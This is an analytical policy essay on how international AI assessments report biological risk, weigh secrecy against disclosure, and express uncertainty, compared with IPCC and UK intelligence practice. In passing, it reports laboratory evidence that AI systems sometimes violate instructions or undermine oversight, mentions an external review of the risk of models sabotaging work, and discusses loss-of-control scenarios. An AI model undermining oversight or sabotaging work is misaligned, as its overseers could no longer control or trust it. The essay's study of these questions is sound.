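Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to look for dangerous sequences in customers' orders. For a 2025 paper in *Science*, a team led by researchers at Microsoft (Wittmann et al.) used AI tools to redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. The software's developers then updated most of the programs, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

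Publishing everything would have given attackers designs to try, including the ones that still got through. The team instead gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that sorts the material by how hazardous it is. People who want access have to say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on its use.

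Managed access, in which a gatekeeper shares withheld details only with vetted people, lets specialists check the work while everyone else can still read the main result. But the gatekeeper needs money and expertise for as long as the material remains dangerous, and has to decide fairly whether an unknown researcher at a small university is as trustworthy as a well-known one at Stanford. A vetted person can also leak a file. Managed access works best when a fairly small group needs the details, as with DNA screening. It would have been harder to use in 2012, when health agencies and laboratories worldwide had a reason to want the H5N1 mutations.

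### Reporting everything that isn't dangerous

Readers often lack information that would not help an attacker. STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 things that developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks, including the number of questions, how graders scored the answers, how well human experts did, which safeguards were on, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

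If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. The standard measures only how well a developer has described a test, so a badly designed test could score well if its description were complete. Outsiders could then see from the description that the test was bad.

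*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report supplied at least part of the information for at least one test. None of the reports met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question from its benchmarks or fully described how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model.

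The missing details affected how readers would understand the results:

- OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asked for a single correct answer. This suggested no progress. The test's makers later used a harder version, in which a model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.
- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model came out ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the others. One comparison is imperfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.
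- Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan.

In the first case, OpenAI could not have followed the harder version's method because that version came out after its report, but the example still shows why outsiders need to know which version a company used. In the last case, Anthropic could have published one question with the dangerous words removed, as OpenAI had done elsewhere.

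Reed and colleagues were applying a standard they had all helped to write, STREAM, and some of the scoring required judgement. At least two of them independently assessed most of the tests, and they asked the companies to point out mistakes. They also chose companies that already published more than most. Some other developers had released no safety report for their leading models, so the industry as a whole was less open than these results suggest. The companies they assessed may have improved their reports since.

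### Letting someone else read the full version

Developers already share details of some tests with government institutes. An institute can employ people with security clearance and, unlike any company, can compare results from several developers. However, it relies on what developers choose to hand over, and then decides what to tell the public. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may also be reluctant to criticise them.

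A company can also give an independent organisation its full report and let it publish an opinion. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, and had access to material that the public version left out. Such a review is most useful when the reviewer says whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusions. Readers learn very little from being told only that an outside expert has read the report. The review's value also depends on who chose the reviewer, how much time they had, and whether they could publish criticism without the company's permission.

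### Proving that a finding existed

A cryptographic commitment lets someone prove later that they had a document on a certain date without showing it to anyone at the time. The method works like this:

1. The author runs the document through a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string.
2. The author publishes the string. Nobody can work backwards from it to the document. If the document is so short that someone might guess its contents, the author adds some random characters first.
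3. When it is safe to do so, the author publishes the document.
4. Anyone can run the document through the same function and check that the strings match.

Anthropic used commitments of this kind in April 2026 for software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found and the software's owners had not yet fixed. Such commitments suit computer security well, because a flaw usually becomes much less dangerous once people install a fix. But a method for making a biological virus more contagious might never become safe to publish, in which case readers would never see the document.

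A matching string shows that the document existed and that nobody has changed it, but not that it was accurate. A company could also commit to ten findings and later reveal only the three that turned out well. To prevent this, the company would have to promise in advance to reveal every document by a certain date or explain publicly why it had not.

The methods complement each other, because each lets different people check different things:

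| Method | Who sees the sensitive details | What everyone else can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Approved applicants | The main findings, and the rules for access | Leaks, and unfair or slow decisions |
| Reporting standard | Nobody, or a third party | Most of the method | A company can omit a whole test |
| Sharing with a government institute | Officials | Whatever the institute publishes | The institute may say very little |
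| External review of the full report | The reviewer | The reviewer's opinion | The company may control the terms |
| Cryptographic commitment | Nobody until later | That the document existed and is unchanged | Accuracy, and findings that the company never reveals |

None of these methods reveals a test that a company has kept entirely secret. To learn of such a test, the public has to rely on employees who speak up, officials with a right to ask, or a legal duty to report.

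### What California and the EU require

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their safety practices and testing, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test AI models. California's governor had asked for the report, which took no position on any particular bill. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, also worked on STREAM and the 2026 Safety Report, so the three documents are not fully independent sources of support for openness.

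California passed a law known as SB 53 later that year, and it took effect in January 2026. The European Union took a different route. Its AI Act places duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. The rules on publication differ in several respects:

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
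|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow the main rules | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that sign the safety chapter and provide models with "systemic risk" |
| What they publish | A safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
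| What they may remove | Information whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law | Details that would undermine safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information |
| What happens to the full version | The company keeps the removed information for five years | The EU's AI Office receives the framework and the model reports |

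SB 53 requires a company to describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of removing it, so readers should at least know that something is missing. The EU code does more to ensure that a public authority sees the details, because a company may remove material from the AI Office's copy of a model report only if national security law requires it. The best arrangement would combine the two, telling the public what kind of information is missing and letting an official read it.

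Both sets of rules allow removals for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Both interests are legitimate, but they justify different amounts of secrecy. Removing a pathogen's name protects the public, while removing details of training methods mainly protects the company. If the company labels both "sensitive", outsiders can't tell whose interests a removal protects.

Neither set of rules requires companies to publish a list of every test they have run. SB 53 covers the assessments a company carries out under a safety framework that it writes itself. Companies must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to involve any. The situation in the example, with seven reassuring results out of seven, could therefore still occur under either system, although SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious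 dangers.

### What the asterisks mean

According to the note above its reference list, the Safety Report marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published the work or if more than half of the authors are affiliated with such a company.

The asterisks show how much of the evidence on biological risk comes from the companies whose products are being assessed. All four sources for the graph comparing AI models with experts on biology tests have an asterisk, as does the system card that reported Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial. The study behind the Virology Capabilities Test does not have one.

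An asterisk doesn't mean that a source is wrong. Companies have the best access to their own models, and a company's admission that its model gave dangerous help is more credible than a claim that the model was harmless, because the admission could lead to stricter rules. But readers should ask whether anyone outside the company has confirmed the result, and whether the company might have run other tests it didn't report.

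The lack of an asterisk is also less informative than it looks. The rule is based on counting authors, so it doesn't reflect who funded or led the work. Microsoft researchers led the paper by Wittmann and colleagues, but it has no asterisk because most of its twelve authors worked elsewhere. The Safety Report also cites, without an asterisk, a web page of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry consortium that helped pay for the laboratory trial of novices. The consortium is presumably exempt because it isn't a for-profit company. The key points at the start of the section on biological and chemical risks have no references, so people who read only those points won't see any asterisks.

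### Openness or secrecy?

People who favour openness argue that a result deserves trust only if others have had a chance to find its flaws. Companies test models under pressure to release them, and their own staff may miss a problem or prefer not to see it. Outsiders noticed that o3 had improved on a test where OpenAI's figures showed no change. Publication also lets governments and hospitals prepare for a danger, and makes it harder for a company to behave as Merck did.

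The best reply is that a result can be checked without being shown to everyone. A few dozen vetted specialists could find most of the mistakes in a biological evaluation, and they would be far less likely to misuse it than the general public. This argument is stronger for the details of a dangerous method than for judgements about what a result means, because economists, doctors and security experts may each notice something the specialists missed.

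The main argument for secrecy is that an evaluator can later release withheld information that proves harmless, but can't take back published information that helps to cause a pandemic. They may also fail to foresee how someone could use a published detail by combining it with other information or getting help from a more capable AI model. This is a strong reason for caution when there is even a small chance of very large harm.

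But delaying disclosure can do irreversible harm too. If a company finds that its model helps novices far more than expected and keeps quiet for a year, other developers may release similar models for download without adequate safeguards, which is just as hard to undo. The companies that screen DNA orders could improve their software only because researchers told them about its weaknesses.

The argument for secrecy also hardly applies to most of what STREAM asks for. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many questions a test contained or whether the human experts had PhDs. A plausible danger should be enough to justify withholding a method, but developers should need a much better reason not to disclose that they ran a test or whether the model passed it.

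Evaluators will occasionally have a reason to withhold part of a finding. If an evaluator announced that a model had found an easy way to modify a particular virus, the announcement alone could be an attention hazard. The evaluator could still say that the model had passed a test of a serious biological capability, tell the relevant authorities which virus was involved, and ask them to confirm publicly that they had seen the evidence.

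## How do the assessments express uncertainty and disagreement?

Governments need to know how far to trust each finding in an assessment, even where the evidence is thin or partly secret. The IPCC and British intelligence analysts indicate this with fixed terms whose meanings they publish. The two AI assessments mostly use ordinary words such as "could" and "uncertain", so readers have to work out for themselves how strong a claim is.

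### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's current system comes from a 2010 guidance note for its authors. The note has one scale for confidence (how well supported a finding is) and another for likelihood (how probable an outcome is).

To reach a confidence level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement across the scientific community, rather than just among themselves, as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula for combining them, and the level is not a probability.

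Which scale to use depends on what scientists know:

- If they poorly understand what drives an outcome, or can't measure it, authors should not assign a confidence level. They describe the evidence and the agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on.
- If they know the direction of a change but not its size, authors can state their confidence in the direction.
- If they can put a probability on an outcome, using statistics, models or expert elicitation, authors can use a likelihood term such as "very likely".

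Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know the odds, as when nobody has studied the question. The phrase expresses a probability, like the odds of a coin toss.

In recent IPCC reports, a likelihood term implies at least high confidence unless the authors state otherwise. The IPCC can still mention a severe outcome that scientists understand poorly. In 2021 it wrote that it couldn't rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, and marked this as low confidence because of gaps in what scientists know about ice sheets.

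Fixed terms also let readers follow a finding from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that human activity had caused most of the recent warming. It raised the rating to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013.

### The British yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a similar scale, called the probability yardstick. The words overlap with the IPCC's, but the numbers differ:

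| IPCC term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | 0–5% |

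A British analyst would call an event with a 60% probability "likely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". Such terms are useful only to readers who know which scale the writer used.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has applied the yardstick to AI. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027. Bengio and colleagues write only that it "remains uncertain" whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

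The NCSC's judgements are easier to act on, and anyone can check the second one in 2027. If such attacks come sooner, that won't by itself show that the yardstick is unreliable, because "unlikely" allows for roughly a three in ten chance. However, the agency doesn't publish the intelligence behind its judgements. Bengio and colleagues cite their evidence but usually give no probability, so readers can check their sources more easily than their conclusions.

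### Ordinary words in the AI assessments

Bengio and colleagues do not define words such as "likely" in their introduction or in their account of how they wrote the Safety Report. Nor do they attach confidence levels to their findings on biological weapons, loss of control or jobs. The main text of the United Nations report has no scale either. Both groups express uncertainty in other ways:

| Device | Example | What a reader still doesn't know |
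|---|---|---|
| "Could" or "may" | AI could widen inequality of income and wealth | Whether the chance is 2% or 80% |
| "Likely" | AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks | How likely, and by when |
| "Remains uncertain" | Whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more | Whether the odds are even or unknown |
| "Mixed" evidence | The effect of AI companions on loneliness | Whether studies conflict or looked at different people |
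| "Could not rule out" | Developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons | How probable the developers thought it was |
| "Experts disagree" | Loss of control | How many experts hold each view |
| A named evidence gap | The effect of AI on actual weapons development | How far better evidence might change the conclusion |
| A general disclaimer | No UN panel member need endorse every point | Which points, and how many members had doubts |

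The phrase "could not rule out" fits any probability above zero, and it reflects who has the burden of proof more than how likely the harm is. If a company adds safeguards because it can't show that a model is safe, it is requiring proof of safety. That may be wise, but the added safeguards aren't evidence that the model is dangerous.

Readers sometimes learn more from ordinary words than they would from a fixed scale. The UN panel calls some older test results "a floor, not a ceiling", so readers know the figures are probably too low. The IPCC has no standard term for the direction of a likely error.

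But without a fixed scale, authors can describe the same evidence differently without noticing. In one chapter, the UN panel writes that there are documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates. In a later box, it writes more cautiously that some experts attribute recent cases to AI-enabled interference, while others contest this. Someone who reads only the first passage will think the matter is settled. If the panel had needed to give each passage a confidence level, it would probably have noticed the conflict.

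The panel's general disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so a finding that all 40 members support looks the same as one that ten of them doubt. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", which is unclear but presumably means that the agreement isn't unanimous.

The first Safety Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was more open about dissent in one respect, because it included a separate section headed "Differing views". Its contributors stated that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major". The 2026 edition has no such section. It describes disagreements within the chapters, where readers can see what each is about, but doesn't identify which contributors took each side.

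### One biological finding in four reports

The assessments have described the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons four times in just over two years, and the wording has become stronger:

| Report | Description of the danger | Evidence that had recently appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, May 2024 | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | A few small studies, without clear signs of uplift |
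| Safety Report, January 2025 | AI is lowering some barriers for novices and experts, but its practical use to novices is uncertain | Tests in which AI sometimes wrote better plans than experts with internet access |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | AI matches or beats experts on many tests, but its effect on real risk is substantially uncertain | Better scores on laboratory troubleshooting, and a company trial on proxy tasks |
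| UN report, July 2026 | Studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise threshold, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood | A laboratory trial with a null result, and a study in which AI helped novices on a computer |

The first two changes follow the evidence fairly well. In 2024 Bengio had little evidence and wrote that future large-scale threats were "hard to rule out". This was a useful warning, since "no strong evidence" of a danger may just mean that hardly anyone has looked. By January 2025 models were writing better plans, and a year later they were beating most experts at troubleshooting. The reports described these gains but still called the effect on real attacks uncertain.

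The wording varies within the 2026 edition too. In one section, Bengio and colleagues state that AI "can lower existing expertise barriers", report that "some experts" think it makes weapons development somewhat easier, and describe the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed". Later in the section, they write that controlled studies and benchmarks suggest AI can give substantially more help than the internet alone. Each statement has some support, but a minister's adviser could quote only the one that fits the minister's position.

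The UN panel's sentence is harder to justify. The panel writes that studies show AI lowering the threshold for "developing and deploying" bioengineered agents, but it cites none there. Researchers have shown that AI can help with questions, written plans and computer tasks, but they have not tested whether it helps anyone deploy a biological agent. The largest public laboratory trial, published between the two reports, had a null result, which gave the panel no reason to use firmer language about practical work.

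The four statements are also hard to compare because the first is about risk, the second about barriers, the third about test scores, and the fourth about an expertise threshold. A reader can't tell how much of the change comes from new evidence and how much from a new choice of subject. The IPCC mostly avoided this problem in its statements on recent warming by repeating nearly the same claim in each report and changing the rating.

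### The same finding in IPCC style

To put the biological finding into IPCC style, authors would first have to split it into separate claims. They would also have to agree on the ratings, so the ones below only illustrate the method:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI models match or beat experts on many written tests of relevant biology | Robust | High | High |
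| AI helps novices more than the internet alone does with biology tasks on a computer | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| AI makes novices more likely to succeed at laboratory work | Limited | Low | Low |
| AI has increased the number of people who could make a biological weapon | Limited | Low | None assigned |
| Someone will use AI to cause an epidemic by a given date | Limited | Low | None assigned |

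The claims about capability are near the top of the table, and confidence falls as the claims get closer to actual harm. An author might reasonably rate the evidence for the first claim as medium, because AI companies produced many of the scores.

An assessment can't honestly assign the last two confidence levels, because nobody has measured how many people could make a weapon with AI or how many would try. The IPCC's rule for poorly understood processes fits this case. Under that rule, an assessment would describe the evidence and explain what the outcome depends on, without assigning a confidence level.

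The IPCC does accept expert elicitation as a basis for likelihood. Forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% a year for a large human-caused epidemic, which an author could translate as "exceptionally unlikely". But the middle half of the answers in one survey spanned a 200-fold range, so a single term would suggest much more knowledge than the forecasters had.

The standard terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. If AI raised an annual risk from 0.2% to 0.9%, it would more than quadruple the danger, yet both figures are "exceptionally unlikely". The period makes a large difference too. Suppose that the risk is a constant 1% a year and that each year is independent. The chance of at least one such event is then:

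- 1% in one year, which is "exceptionally unlikely";
- 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, in ten years, which is "very unlikely";
- 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, in fifty years, which is "about as likely as not".

For rare events, authors should give a range of numbers and the time period they cover, and explain where the numbers came from. A word from the scale won't help if they can't do this.

### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

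The phrase "mixed evidence" can mislead, as the evidence on jobs shows. The United Nations panel reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but near-zero effects in Denmark. It takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The 15% figure is a decline relative to less exposed workers, so it doesn't mean that 15% of the jobs disappeared. If employment fell by 5% among more exposed workers and grew by 12% among less exposed workers, the relative decline would be about 15% (0.95 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.85).

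The two results also concern different groups of people. Bengio and colleagues cite a national US study that, like the Danish one, found no clear link between AI and overall employment. Other researchers found that employment fell among young workers in US jobs exposed to AI but held steady or grew among older workers in those jobs. Since the United States shows both a decline among young workers and little effect overall, the two results may not conflict.

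For example, suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, of whom 100 are aged 22 to 25. If employment in the young group falls by 15%, 15 jobs disappear. If employers hire 15 more older workers, an increase of less than 2% in that group, total employment stays the same. A study of the whole occupation would find no effect, while a study of young workers would find a large one.

To show that institutions explain the difference, researchers would have to compare workers of the same age in both countries, over the same period and with the same measure of exposure to AI. Meanwhile, an assessment could report three findings instead of a single "mixed" one: young workers in some exposed US jobs have done worse than their peers (medium confidence), AI caused much of the gap (low confidence), and AI has so far had little effect on total employment in the two countries (medium confidence). A panel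 would again have to agree on the ratings, but a government could use these findings to help young people find work without assuming that mass unemployment had begun.

The UN panel is more cautious in its closing list of evidence gaps, which includes the effects on jobs, than in its earlier point about institutions. Bengio and colleagues are clearer. They write in the heading of their discussion that early effects are mixed but seem to fall on certain jobs and on junior workers.

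Forecasts of the longer-term effects raise a different problem, which is how much prominence to give a minority view. In 2024 Bengio wrote that economists considered a dramatic fall in the demand for labour "relatively fringe". The summary of the 2026 edition presents this view as one of two sides, with some economists expecting new jobs to offset losses and others arguing that widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Economists may have changed their minds as AI improved, but neither passage gives the number who hold each view, so readers can't tell whether opinion changed or only the presentation did.

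The UN panel describes one survey figure in two ways, which makes the figure's meaning unclear. The survey asked economists, AI researchers and others for forecasts about the United States. In the main text, the panel gives a median forecast of about 1.2% a year by 2030 for AI's contribution to total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain). In the footnote, it gives the same 1.2% as productivity growth, without attributing it to AI. These are very different forecasts, because productivity would probably grow somewhat without AI.

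According to the same footnote, most of the variation came from experts who disagreed about the economic results even when they assumed the same progress in AI. A government that knew exactly how fast AI would improve would therefore still be uncertain about what would happen to its economy.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is harder to describe because its consequences could be extreme and experts disagree about whether it could happen at all. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others consider them likely enough, given their severity, to deserve attention. The 2025 edition described a third group, who thought loss of control was likely within several years. Readers of the newer edition can't tell whether that group shrank or was merged with another.

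Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. Explaining the disagreement is more useful than only reporting it, because a government can study each of these questions separately.

The United Nations panel writes that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy. This gives the direction of change but not the size of the risk. A doubling, for example, could take it from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 10% to 20%. Although the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, its passages on loss of control don't mention that experts disagree about how probable it is.

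The two groups may also mean different things by the term. Bengio and colleagues discuss cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel's phrase could cover one agent that ignores its instructions until someone disconnects it. This is much more probable than a permanent loss of control, so applying a likelihood for one to the other would be badly misleading.

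An IPCC author could divide the subject by the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary:

- **Capability.** Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not operate autonomously for long enough, or combine the necessary skills reliably enough, to cause loss of control. An author might give this medium or high confidence as of December 2025.
- **Propensity.** There is good evidence, mostly from laboratory tests, that AI systems sometimes violate instructions or undermine oversight, but much less that this behaviour would persist in a form that people couldn't correct.
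- **Opportunity.** The danger depends on the access and permissions that people give to AI systems. Scientists can describe the consequences of different choices, but can't treat the choices themselves as facts of nature.

Assessments can't honestly give an overall likelihood based on this. The IPCC's treatment of sea-level rise is a better model. The IPCC describes the outcome, says it can't rule it out, marks its confidence as low and explains why. However, scientists know from the distant past that ice sheets can collapse, whereas there is no past case of permanent loss of control over AI. Authors should make that difference clear, or the comparison will make the AI scenario seem better supported than it is.

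The assessments could also report surveys of experts, including the range of answers and who took part. Readers would learn more from this than from the words "some" and "others". But experts who agree to answer questions about catastrophe may not be typical of their field, and their average answer would still be a guess.

### Agreement without probabilities

Another way to handle disagreement is to write about what people agree on. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out what AI safety researchers should study. It followed a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and government safety institutes.

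People can agree on research priorities while disagreeing widely about the danger. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% may both want better tests. On biological weapons, for example, the document recommends uplift studies, practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and wider screening of orders for synthetic DNA, all of which people can support without agreeing on the probability of an attack.

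Bengio and colleagues also describe the science on sexual images of children and similar abuse as comparatively mature, and see the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards. This is more useful to a government than a general remark about uncertainty, because it shows that the main need isn't more research.

Not every statement in the document is cautious, despite the agreement behind it. The executive summary describes AI behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control. Five months earlier, the Safety Report had stated that there was not enough evidence to determine whether such behaviour would lead to loss of control. New cases had come to light in between, but the summary gives no level of confidence for its stronger claim. Bengio also sat on the document's steering committee, so the document isn't an independent check on the Safety Report or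 the UN panel.

A list of shared priorities also can't show a government how worried to be, because it doesn't record which contributors thought a danger was unlikely or would rather have spent the money on something else. The list is useful to a research funder but not much help to a minister who has to weigh a danger against the benefits of AI.

### Should AI assessments use fixed terms?

Fixed terms would make it easier to compare editions and to notice when a report contradicts itself. They would also distinguish harms called improbable because researchers have studied them well from harms called improbable because a few experts guessed so. The word "uncertain" can cover both, but a government should prepare for surprises much more in the second case. If authors gave probabilities that events would happen by a set date, others could later check how often they had been right.

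Sceptics can reply that climate scientists have long records, well-tested physics and models that many teams run independently, while AI researchers have little of this. A label such as "medium confidence" could make a weak judgement look scientific. Even in climate science, a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, found that some IPCC authors had attached high confidence to statements that had little evidence or were too vague to be proved wrong.

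AI also changes faster than an assessment can. A confidence level based on evidence from December may be wrong by July, and readers may remember the confidence level but forget its date. Published definitions also do not guarantee that readers will understand the terms as intended.

The probability of many AI harms is also hard to estimate because it depends on what governments and companies do about them. In 2024 Bengio noted that experts often disagreed about the risks because they expected different responses from society. If governments prevent a disaster because of a forecast, the forecast will look wrong even if it was reasonable.

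The IPCC partly addresses this by making many of its projections conditional on scenarios for future emissions. AI assessments could do the same with the OECD's four scenarios for progress up to 2030. An assessment might rate an outcome as unlikely if progress stalls, but likely if progress accelerates and safeguards stay as they are, without predicting which scenario will occur.

On balance, the case for confidence levels is much stronger than the case for likelihood terms. Authors already judge how good the evidence is when they choose between "suggests" and "shows", and ratings for evidence and agreement would make those judgements visible. Authors should use likelihood terms only for clearly defined events with a date, and only when they have data or a careful elicitation. For most of the severe harms the assessments cover, they would leave the likelihood blank and explain why.

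The ratings would take time, because authors would have to discuss every important finding and record their reasons. The IPCC takes years over each set of reports, while the Safety Report comes out about once a year. Its authors could start with the key points at the beginning of each section, which busy officials are most likely to read.

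## What do policymakers and the public understand from these statements?

Precise wording helps only if readers understand it as intended. Psychologists have tested this with climate reports and with news about unemployment, migration and COVID-19. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on how readers interpret the wording of either AI assessment. The experiments described here tested the public rather than government officials, so applying their results to officials takes some guesswork.

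### How readers interpret "very likely"

The psychologist David Budescu led the largest test of the IPCC's likelihood terms, published in 2014. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that more than 10,000 people in 24 countries took part. Participants read sentences containing the IPCC's terms in their own language, and gave the lowest and highest probability they thought each one expressed. One randomly chosen group saw only the words, while the other also saw the numbers, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)".

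Only 27% of the first group understood the terms as the IPCC meant them, compared with 40% of the second. For the most extreme terms, adding the numbers doubled the share of correct answers. Most people underestimated the probabilities the IPCC meant by its high-probability terms and overestimated those it meant by its low-probability terms. In an example from Fordham University, where Budescu worked, a sentence says that heatwaves will "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC meant a probability above 90%, but the vast majority of readers took it to mean around 70%.

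Even with the number in front of them, most people gave a different answer from the IPCC's. Budescu thought they might have mixed in their own beliefs about the weather, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. Readers with strong views about AI may well do the same.

When readers take probability words to mean something less extreme than intended, it is harder for them to tell a likely harm from an unlikely one. Suppose an assessment gives one AI harm a 95% chance and another a 1% chance, but expresses both only in words. If readers take these words to mean 70% and 20%, a 95-fold difference shrinks to 3.5-fold.

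N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no reason to change the system. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had attended the launch of a recent report and none had "raised any serious objection". But a delegate who misreads "very likely" as 70% has no reason to object, because the sentence still makes sense to them.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Officials and scientists often worry that admitting how much they don't know will make people stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether this happens. In the first experiment, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group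 read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, studied 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague statement of uncertainty. The range did little damage to trust, but the vague statement did more.

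| Change compared with no mention of uncertainty | Range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, van der Bles and colleagues (standard deviations) | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source, van der Bles and colleagues (standard deviations) | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Trust in the number, Kerr and colleagues (points on a seven-point scale) | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the source, Kerr and colleagues (points on a seven-point scale) | −0.06 | −0.12 |

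A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary. A fall of 0.55 standard deviations means there is about a 65% chance that a random person who read the vague statement would trust the number less than a random person who read nothing about uncertainty. That chance would be 50% if the statement had no effect, and it is about 54% for someone who read the range. Neither team found a clear effect of a range on trust in the source.

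Van der Bles and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a numeric range, with 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article about unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group thought the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the first group did.

AI assessments often make claims about the future, which people might judge differently from claims about the present. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK either the average number of daily COVID-19 deaths in the past week or a forecast for the next week. People trusted the forecast about as much as the current figure, and adding a range made no significant difference to their trust in either. But forecasting deaths a week ahead is much easier than forecasting what AI will do by 2030.

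These are averages, and some people react badly to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

A small loss of trust in a number isn't necessarily a problem because, as van der Bles and colleagues point out, readers should trust a weak estimate less. It matters more that readers can tell a weak estimate from a strong one, but when the team halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. Readers may notice a range without thinking about its width.

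### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

The finding that readers misunderstand likelihood terms probably applies best to AI assessments, since it held in many countries and languages. If AI assessments adopt such terms, readers will likely misunderstand them in the same ways.

The finding about ranges applies only to numerical estimates. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about a number or claim itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it, and they tested only the first. Much of the uncertainty in the AI assessments is indirect, for example when the only study used a proxy task. A confidence level would express this, but these experiments don't show how readers would respond to one.

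They do suggest that phrases such as "remains uncertain" may be a poor choice, since they resemble the vague statements that lowered trust.

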